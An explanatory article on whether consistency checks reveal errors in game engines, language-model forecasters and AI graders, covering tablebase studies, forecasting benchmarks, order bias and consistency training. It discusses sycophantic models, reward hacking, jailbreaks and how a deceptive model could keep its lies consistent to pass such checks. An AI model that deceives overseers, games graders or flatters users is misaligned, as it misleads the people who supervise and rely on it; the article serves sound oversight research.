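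A program can convert rotated versions of a board to the same input without looking ahead. An engine that fails the rotation check is therefore not using a fact about the rules that would have improved its answers.

Fluri and colleagues treat Leela's evaluation as an estimate of the result under the best play by both sides, so different evaluations of a board and its rotation can't both be right. An evaluation could also be treated as a forecast of how Leela would do from that position, because its networks learn from games the engine plays against itself. If Leela plays worse on the rotated board, different forecasts for the two boards may both be accurate. But then the error is in Leela's play, because the correct result is the same for both boards and at least one of Leela's results must differ from it.

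### What do endgame tablebases add?

With tablebases, researchers can count mistakes directly. Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces, using positions where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), on which their paper is based, adds a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Leela, using its stronger network, made a mistake.

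| Pieces on the board | Network only | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0092% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

With 400 simulations, Leela made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. The error rate was 25 times as high in the five-piece endgame, but the researchers chose that endgame partly because it is difficult. We can't apply these rates to the middlegame, but they confirm that a very strong engine makes real mistakes even with only four or five pieces on the board, and that more search removes most of them.

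These results can't show whether the positions with contradictory evaluations are also the ones Leela gets wrong. Haque, Wei and Müller treated symmetric positions as one, so Leela evaluated only one version of each board and there was no second evaluation to compare. They list a test of symmetric positions as future work.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested the same releases as the consistency study, Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. But the paper also judged moves rather than evaluations, and it did not compare equivalent boards. None of these tablebase studies tests whether the positions an engine evaluates inconsistently are the ones it misjudges.

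The test would be fairly simple to run. Several of the endgames have no pawns, so a researcher could give Leela all eight versions of each board and look up the correct result. A contradiction always contains an error, because if Leela evaluates one version as a likely win and another as a likely draw, at least one evaluation is badly off. The test would measure what share of errors come with a contradiction. If Leela misjudged 1,000 boards and contradicted itself on 100 of them, checking for contradictions would miss the other 900.

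### The same wrong answer every time

KataGo, a strong Go program, can make an error that looks stable. Haque, Husna and colleagues tested it on endgame puzzles that split into separate regions, which lets a program calculate perfect play. In one position, only one move wins. KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 10% and gives three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The researchers extended the search to 200,000 nodes, and KataGo switched between the three losing moves without ever choosing the winning one.

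KataGo's estimated winning chance stayed at around 30–34% in both shorter and longer searches, although the correct figure is 100%. A tester who compared two of these estimates would find a gap of at most about four points. A gap of that size proves only that at least one estimate is off by about two points or more, when both are off by at least 66. The researchers did not rotate or reflect the board, so this example shows only that searches of different lengths agreed. KataGo might still have contradicted itself on an equivalent board.

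Haque found a similar case in a five-piece chess endgame. Leela's network picks a winning move, as does a search of up to 36 simulations, but from 37 to 80,187 simulations the search picks a move that only draws. A tester who tried 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would see the same wrong move each time and could easily take the agreement as evidence that the move was right.

A consistency check is especially likely to miss errors that follow a pattern. In positions with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish without search failed to keep the win in 2,388 of 931,942 cases. Sadmine and colleagues found that White was attacking the pawn in 87% of those failures, compared with 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. A left-right reflection leaves the pawn under attack. If the attack misleads the network, the network will probably choose the matching wrong move on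 the reflected board and pass the check.

### Forecasts that come due

Forecasts allow a more direct comparison of consistency with accuracy, because anyone can check them once the date arrives. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues could measure only consistency, since their questions were about events still years away. They counted a violation score above 0.2 as a strong failure. GPT-4 failed strongly on 10.9% of questions paired with their negations, 12.5% of reworded questions and 16.0% of questions asked about successive years.

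For example, the chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 100%. If the two forecasts add up to more than 120% or less than 80%, the model fails the check. By the $d/2$ bound, at least one forecast is then more than 10 points away from the best available forecast.

GPT-4 failed 58.8% of the tests of Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the probability of the second given the first. For events $A$ and $B$, it requires

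$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A) = P(B)\,P(A\mid B),$$

because each side is the probability that both events happen. The much higher failure rate is partly due to the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as a strong failure, compared with 20 for negation.

Some of GPT-4's failures may also be random variation, since the control with repeated questions used only GPT-3.5-turbo.

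In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) extended this work to questions with known outcomes. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, several of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

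"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that Trump is elected and a 70% chance that someone else is. A trader can sell the model two bets that each pay a dollar if they win, one on Trump for 50 cents and one on anyone else for 70 cents. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader collects $1.20, pays out $1 and makes 20 cents whoever is elected.

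In the study's version, the price moves as the trader trades, which limits the profit. If a model gives an event the probability $p$ and its negation the probability $r$, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)r}\right).$$

The profit is zero when $p+r=1$. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

This measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to 10 points less than 100%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 10 points more, but the profit is nearly six times as large in the first case. The 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other forecast puts that chance at 1%, so the fair price of insurance against that outcome differs by a factor of eleven.

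The researchers also used a "frequentist" measure, based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often each event occurs. It measures how unlikely the contradiction would be if it came only from chance in those simulations.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The table shows the correlation between the amount of contradiction and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate.

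| Check | Forecasting sites, profit | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News questions, profit | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

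More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the relationship varied widely between checks. There were also only 14 forecasters for the questions from forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions. With 12 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The forecasters weren't fully independent, since some were the same model with a different prompt. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 results for individual checks, so it probably overstates the relationship.

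Better models may just be better at both tasks. To check, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores, so they may carry some information beyond general ability, though the sample is too small to be sure. The paper also cites an earlier study by Raj and colleagues (2023), which found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human falsehoods, which a model can repeat consistently however a question is worded.

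These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they leave the same gap as the tablebase studies. A model that often contradicts itself may forecast poorly overall even if its worst forecasts aren't the contradictory ones. A researcher could check this by comparing the Brier scores of the same model's contradictory and consistent forecasts.

The choice of check matters. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as well as one on how new evidence should change a forecast. The rules of probability imply that it also passes four more of their ten checks, including those for "A and B" and "A or B". But it fails on conditional probability, because if $A$ has a 50% chance, and $B$ has a 50% chance given $A$, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. The conditional checks were also the best guide to accuracy, perhaps because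 a model can't pass them just by giving cautious answers.

The study includes another 3,000 checks on forecasts for events up to 2028. Once those dates pass, researchers will be able to test whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years.

### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

Fluri and colleagues tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. They told the model to write down the opposite question first, consider both questions, and give probabilities that add up to one. The table shows the percentage of strong failures before and after this change, at temperature zero.

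| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

The prompt reduced negation failures in both models but did not reliably improve results on the other two checks, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule. GPT-4 did worse on both, but by only five questions each, which could be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on paraphrasing and better on Bayes' rule. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 improved slightly on both. Fluri and colleagues treat the results as a small piece of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others.

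They also told the models to reduce each question to a short standard version and answer that instead. If every wording led to the same standard version, the model would answer the same question each time. But the models produced different standard versions for different wordings, and paraphrase failures did not fall.

Paleka and colleagues wrote a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that corrects a model's forecasts mathematically. It asks the model a question and some related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to exploit any contradiction, and returns the one for the original question. For example, if the model gives 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the consistent probabilities are about 45% and 55%.

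The program doesn't guarantee consistency, because it corrects each answer separately. Suppose the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer by comparing it with the second, and returns about 55%. It corrects the second by comparing it with the third, and returns about 65%. The two corrected answers are still 10 points apart.

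The researchers applied the correction to GPT-4o-mini up to four times, each time on top of the previous correction. The model's forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, especially negation, but they did not reliably become more consistent on the other checks or more accurate.

The formula for squared error helps explain the disappointing result. Suppose a model gives 40% and 60% for two wordings of the same question, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.26. Changing both answers to 50% removes the contradiction and lowers the average to 0.25. At the study's failure threshold, where the answers are about 10 points apart, averaging them improves the score by only 0.0025. The tested forecasters had Brier scores around 0.2, so a gain that small would be very hard to detect.

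The gain also applies to the average of the two answers, but ArbitrageForecaster returns a forecast for only one question. If the model answers the original wording better than the paraphrase, mixing in its answer to the paraphrase can make the forecast worse. Any error the two answers share also remains after the correction. If a model gives an event a 10% chance in every wording and the event happens, the squared error is 0.81, even though there is no contradiction to correct.

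## What can these checks tell people who train systems they cannot fully judge?

People who train language models often ask human raters which of a model's answers are better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. A model that earns high ratings may have learned to give good answers or to give answers that raters approve of. Its behaviour would be the same in either case wherever the raters judge correctly. It would differ where they make mistakes, but the ratings can't show which the model has learned.

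A consistency check can sometimes help, because wording that fools a rater doesn't change the correct answer.

### A rater fooled by wording

Suppose a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 should be 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14. The remainder is right, but finding it is only the first step of the standard method. Dividing 21 by 14 then leaves 7, and dividing 14 by 7 leaves 0, so the answer is 7. A hurried rater notices the user's correct calculation and approves a reply that agrees with the user. If the user simply asks for the greatest common divisor, the same rater works it out and approves only 7.

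The table shows how two models would answer before and after different changes to a question. One has learned to give correct answers and the other to win approval.

| Change to the question | Model that learned correctness | Model that learned approval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the misleading argument | 7, then 7 | 7, then 14 |
| Asking for the "highest common factor" instead | 7, then 7 | 7, then 7 |
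| Rewording a question on which raters hold a false belief however it is put | Correct both times | The same wrong answer both times |

Only the misleading argument produces a contradiction that separates the two explanations. A trainer could spot this contradiction without knowing the right answer, which matters for questions harder than this one. In the last row, the models behave differently, but each is self-consistent, so the check can't distinguish them. The raters would not notice the error either.

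A contradiction is evidence, but not proof, that a model learned approval rather than correctness, because a model that learned correctness but is weak at arithmetic could accept the same wrong argument as the rater. Suppose such a model would accept it 20% of the time, and a model that learned approval 60% of the time. A contradiction then triples the odds that the model learned approval, and a pass halves them. A trainer could make the test more informative by adding equally wrong arguments that raters see through. A model that is weak at arithmetic should accept both kinds, while one that learned approval should mainly accept the kind that fools raters.

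No one appears to have published results of this test on a model trained from human ratings. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the source of the divisor example, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately created a similar ambiguity. They trained models on conversations in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. The rules "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fit these conversations equally well. When users later gave wrong answers, the trained models tended to confirm them. This shows that a model can learn the worse of two rules that fit its training, but not how often that happens, because the researchers left out training runs that didn't produce the fault.

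### Contradictions as evidence of lying

Scalable oversight means supervising a system whose answers people can't reliably judge. In earlier methods, people and capable models work together to reach answers they can be confident are correct. Fluri and colleagues present consistency checks, which look for answers people can be confident are wrong, as a complement to these methods.

The researchers also hope that the checks could expose lies, because they assume that true answers are easier to keep consistent. A model that falsely reports that a factory is safe must also adjust its answers about accidents, staff illness and insurance claims to stay consistent. If testers put these questions to separate copies of the model, no copy has access to the others' answers.

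None of their experiments tests this assumption. They think GPT-4's contradictory forecasts almost certainly came from poor reasoning and a poor picture of the world. But they expect contradictions to become both rarer and a better sign of lying as models improve. The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which a model lies, $l$ the chance that a lie leads to a contradiction, and $e$ the chance that an honest mistake does. The probability that a contradiction comes from a lie is

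$$\frac{\pi l}{\pi l + (1-\pi)e}.$$

If a model lies in 1% of cases, its lies lead to contradictions 20% of the time, and honest mistakes cause contradictions in 10% of the other cases, then only about 2% of contradictions come from lies. If the rate of contradictions from honest mistakes falls to 0.1%, the share that come from lies rises to about 67%. But a more capable model may also be better at keeping its lies consistent. If its lies then lead to contradictions only 0.2% of the time, the share drops back to about 2%. So the researchers' expectation holds only if contradictions from honest mistakes become rarer faster than contradictions from lies do.

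Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that detecting a deceptive model from its behaviour is probably harder than avoiding training one. On this view, researchers should give some priority to understanding what happens inside models. A capable deceptive model could tell the same lie however a question is worded, and separate copies could do so without communicating, because they are the same model.

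"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" partly agrees. It defends testing behaviour because that works now, and supports switching to examining models' internal reasoning if that worked better. It also suggests that the two approaches can support each other, as when its experiments used a legal model's attention weights to choose which fact to reword. This is a reasonable defence of using the checks, but it doesn't answer the objection that a careful liar could pass them.

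### Graders that favour a position

Trainers increasingly replace human raters with language-model graders, which score or compare other models' outputs. A model trained on these grades can learn the grader's mistakes, so contradictions between grades matter even when nobody knows which answer is best. The simplest check is to show a grader two answers, swap their order and ask again.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 13 graders without human labels. They collected 650 questions and six answers to each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. Each grader compared every pair in both orders and could call a tie. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, as happens when a trainer samples several answers from a model and rewards the best.

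The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order, for six of the graders.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 was inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure in the detailed results is 43.6%. A grader that picked a winner at random each time would be inconsistent on half of the pairs, so several graders did little better than chance on the hard set.

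Some of these failures are mild, because two answers from the same model may be almost equally good. Others may be random. The researchers asked the grader about each order only once, so they can't separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between replies. They repeated the whole test ten times with two graders and got almost the same average each time, but the average for a grader that chose at random would be just as stable.

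Graders with more order failures also made more mistakes on questions with known answers. The rank correlation across the 13 graders was 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.89 on another. As with the forecasters, this compares whole models rather than single verdicts.

The researchers also had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions. The students' verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But different students judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people and can't be compared directly with the graders'.

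Answer order still affects newer graders. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice changed with the order. It picked whichever answer came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer there, by 273 cases to 27. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the response shown first to GPT-4o-mini won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The same grader can therefore favour opposite positions on different tasks, so a trainer can't apply one fixed correction to it.

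*Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in machine-learning research and tested whether graders preferred the sound original to the flawed version. Graders often chose the original when they saw the two versions in one order but not in the other. In these cases, their explanations usually identified the planted flaw. Another model, which had been told the flaw, judged that they did so 92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These graders could find the flaw but did not do so reliably, so a trainer may learn more from reading the two explanations than from discarding the pair.

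Rankings can still depend on presentation order when a grader scores answers against a list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with one fixed presentation order to rankings that balanced the order. For GPT-OSS-120B, the grader with the least overall bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases, and in those cases a trainer who rewards only the top answer would have rewarded a different one.

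Some early evidence suggests that behavioural and internal checks can be combined. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applied a simple classifier to a grader's internal activity while the grader compared two answers in one order, to predict whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. The classifier beat predictions made without the internal activity for all four graders. However, it detects unstable verdicts, so it could miss a lie that stays the same in both orders.

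A grader can also be consistent and still grade poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score each time for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average scores of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

### Preferences that run in a circle

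A grader can be unaffected by the order in which answers are shown and still contradict itself by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these preferences. A trainer who keeps replacing the current answer with one the grader prefers could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each step looking like an improvement.

Feng and colleagues measured such contradictions by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a grader's preferences to form a ranking, with ties allowed. The grader judges 15 pairs in two orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.08 changes and GPT-5-Chat needed 6.70. If a correct ranking exists for each question, the graders made at least that many errors on average, so at least about 14% of Gemini's verdicts and 22% of GPT-5-Chat's were wrong.

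But most of these changes repair order effects. Each pair whose verdict depends on the order needs at least one change. Gemini's 25.0% failure rate on 15 pairs therefore accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question, leaving 0.33. The other graders have between 0.16 and 0.86 left. Undoing a circle of three preferences that hold in both orders takes two changes, so Gemini's remainder equals about one such circle in every six questions. This may be an underestimate, because repairing a pair affected by order can also break a circle.

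Circles may be rare among individual triples of answers and still affect many questions. Six answers form 20 triples. If 3% of triples were circular, independently of one another, the share of questions with at least one circle would be

$$1-(1-0.03)^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with far more inconsistency on individual documents than overall averages suggest. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer circular preferences in GPT-4o than in the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, so more capable judges seem to be more consistent.

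Feng and colleagues suspected that graders change their criteria from pair to pair. They had graders write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, which reduced order failures by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. A panel of three strong graders barely improved on its best member, lowering order failures on the hard set from 25.0% to 24.5%. When copies of one small model discussed the answers first, its order failures on the easy set rose from 12.9% to 33.4%.

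### Training models to agree with themselves

Trainers can also use consistency as a training signal, which requires few human labels. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this at Google in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one, they recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added an irrelevant cue such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In the other, they trained the model so that its internal activity matched with and without the cue.

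Both methods made models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. The researchers also applied them to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its original answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Matching internal activity had little effect on how often the model refused such requests, but it stopped fewer jailbreaks.

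The improvement carried over to new questions, and the jailbreak tests included some attacks not used in training. The researchers did not test whether the models also became more consistent in unrelated ways, such as in their forecasts for an event and its negation.

This kind of training assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. If it doesn't, the training can make it behave badly with or without the cue. Irpan and colleagues therefore used a jailbreak only if the model refused the plain request.

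Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, examined what happens without that safeguard. They deliberately gave open models four kinds of fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The table shows how often the training reduced each fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Behaves badly in general after training on one kind of bad advice | 72% |
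| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how people score its work | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Sycophancy usually got worse. The two methods that had reduced it at Google now raised it by an average of 18.8 and 10.0 percentage points. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. They suggest that sycophancy persists because it takes much the same form in every task, while reward hacking varies from task to task.

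Agreement itself may not have caused the improvements. When the researchers trained models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency, reward hacking and emergent misalignment also declined in most runs, and sycophancy did not rise on average.

The models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the training had not targeted this behavior. Their average score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The faults were artificial, and the study did not test deliberate scheming, so it can't show how consistency training would affect a model that was hiding its aims.

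### When a test becomes a target

Fluri and colleagues point out that trainers want a model with a consistent picture of the world but can test and train on only a limited number of checks. Neither Fluri and colleagues' prompting experiments nor Paleka and colleagues' corrected forecasts gave much evidence that gains on one check carry over to others.

Training on a check weakens it as a test. Suppose that, before any training on the check, 90% of accurate models and 30% of inaccurate ones pass. A pass then triples the odds that a model is accurate. If trainers reward models for passing until 99% of both groups pass, a pass no longer distinguishes them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could "Goodhart" their measure in this way, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A failure still proves an error, however much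 the model has trained on the check.

The same applies to graders. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a method that removes circular preferences from the data used to train them. This may well produce better graders, but finding few circular preferences in their verdicts would then be weaker evidence of good judgement.

Trainers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. These checks gradually become less useful as tests if trainers repeatedly choose the version of a model that scores best on them, because choosing this way is a form of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random from a large collection, or using a second model to generate checks that the first is likely to fail.

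### Predictions that change the outcome

Fluri and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't directly apply to predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a low probability, customers leave their money where it is and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes a high one, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Let $F(p)$ be the chance of failure after the model publishes the forecast $p$. A forecast is accurate if

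$$p = F(p),$$

and both 5% and 90% satisfy this.

If testers ask two copies of the model about the bank in different words, one copy could answer 5% and the other 90%. The check would count this as a large contradiction, although either forecast would be accurate if the model published it. The proof that a contradiction exposes an error doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the model's reply doesn't affect the correct answer.

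The same difficulty affects decisions. If testers reject a model's recommendation because they found a contradiction, they can't find out whether the model correctly forecast what would happen if they followed it. Fluri and colleagues consider this especially important for superhuman systems that people consult on high-stakes decisions. Their checks don't yet allow for questions with several accurate answers.
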